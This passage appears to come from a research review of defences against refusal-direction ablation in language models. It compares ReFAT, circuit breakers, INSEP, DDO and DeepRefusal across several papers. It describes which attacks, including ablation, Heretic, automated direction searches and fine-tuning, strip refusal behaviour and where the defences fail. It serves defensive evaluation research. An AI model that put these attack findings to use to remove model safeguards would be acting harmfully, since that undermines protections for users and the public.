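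The papers also use the name ReFAT for different models. The version that Yu and colleagues trained answered 97.6% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, while the released checkpoint that Muhamed and colleagues used answered 60.4%. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt the method with other training data, and their versions rarely refuse benign requests. Models trained with latent adversarial training vary too, answering 98.0% of harmless prompts in one paper and 20.8% in another. Gaps this large suggest that the papers tested different checkpoints, in addition to any differences between their judges.

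ReFAT's success also depends on the base model. When Muhamed and colleagues trained their own ReFAT models, standard ablation succeeded on less than 10% of requests for Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but on more than half for Mistral-7B and GLM-4-9B. Mistral-7B is the only one of these models on which Brugere and colleagues also tested ReFAT, with roughly similar results. ReFAT lowered the attack success rate from 86.3% to 57.6% in one paper and the harm score from 0.720 to 0.588 in the other.

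Unsuitable settings seem less important. The search over 100 training runs raised ReFAT's composite score on Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.291 to 0.398, which is still below the undefended model's score.

The claim that ReFAT is worse than no defence depends on averaging over attacks. ReFAT makes weak attacks more effective. Under ordinary ablation, it raises the harm score of Phi-4 from 0.097 to 0.819 and that of Gemma-2-2B from 0.121 to 0.570. But Heretic already breaks both undefended models, with scores of 0.840 and 0.847, and does slightly worse against the ReFAT versions. When the attacker uses the best attack for each model, ReFAT gives a small benefit, with a higher composite score than the undefended model on seven of the eight models.

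Differences in judges and counting rules also make the results harder to compare. Before any attack, 32% of harmful requests succeed against the circuit-breaker model according to one judge, while another table gives an average of 11.3% across three judges, though the prompts may also differ. ART's results in two papers are not directly comparable because Brugere and colleagues average a graded harm score for one chosen edit, while Kuo and colleagues count a success if any of many edited copies succeeds.

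### Comparisons that neither paper makes

Neither comparison includes DeepRefusal or extended refusals, or tests INSEP and DDO together. DDO appeared after Brugere and colleagues ran their evaluation. Ablation succeeds against DeepRefusal only 0.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B. That looks better than any figure here, but circuit breakers also do very well under standard ablation and still fail against a more persistent attacker. DeepRefusal may hold up better, since it also withstood directions built in several other ways, but only a test with repeated removal and an automated search would show whether it does.

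Each of the two main comparisons also lacks a method that the other uses. Muhamed and colleagues do not search over token positions, and Brugere and colleagues do not measure again after each removal. Repeated measurement would be a particularly useful test of INSEP. INSEP's training reduces the difference in means on the intact model, but removing one direction could expose differences that the training did not reduce.

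Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who searches the defended model for the direction that best suppresses refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues ran such a search on undefended models, choosing directions by their effect on the replies. This kind of search doesn't need the difference in means, so making that estimate small or misleading may not stop it. The attack along the whitened direction failed, which is some evidence in INSEP's favour, but that direction also comes from class averages rather than a search for what controls refusal.

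An attacker with the computing power for this search could probably fine-tune the model instead, which already defeats every defence in the grid. The missing test would therefore be more useful for explaining why these defences succeed than for finding their practical limits. It could show whether INSEP and DDO make refusal independent of any single direction or only make the important direction harder to find.
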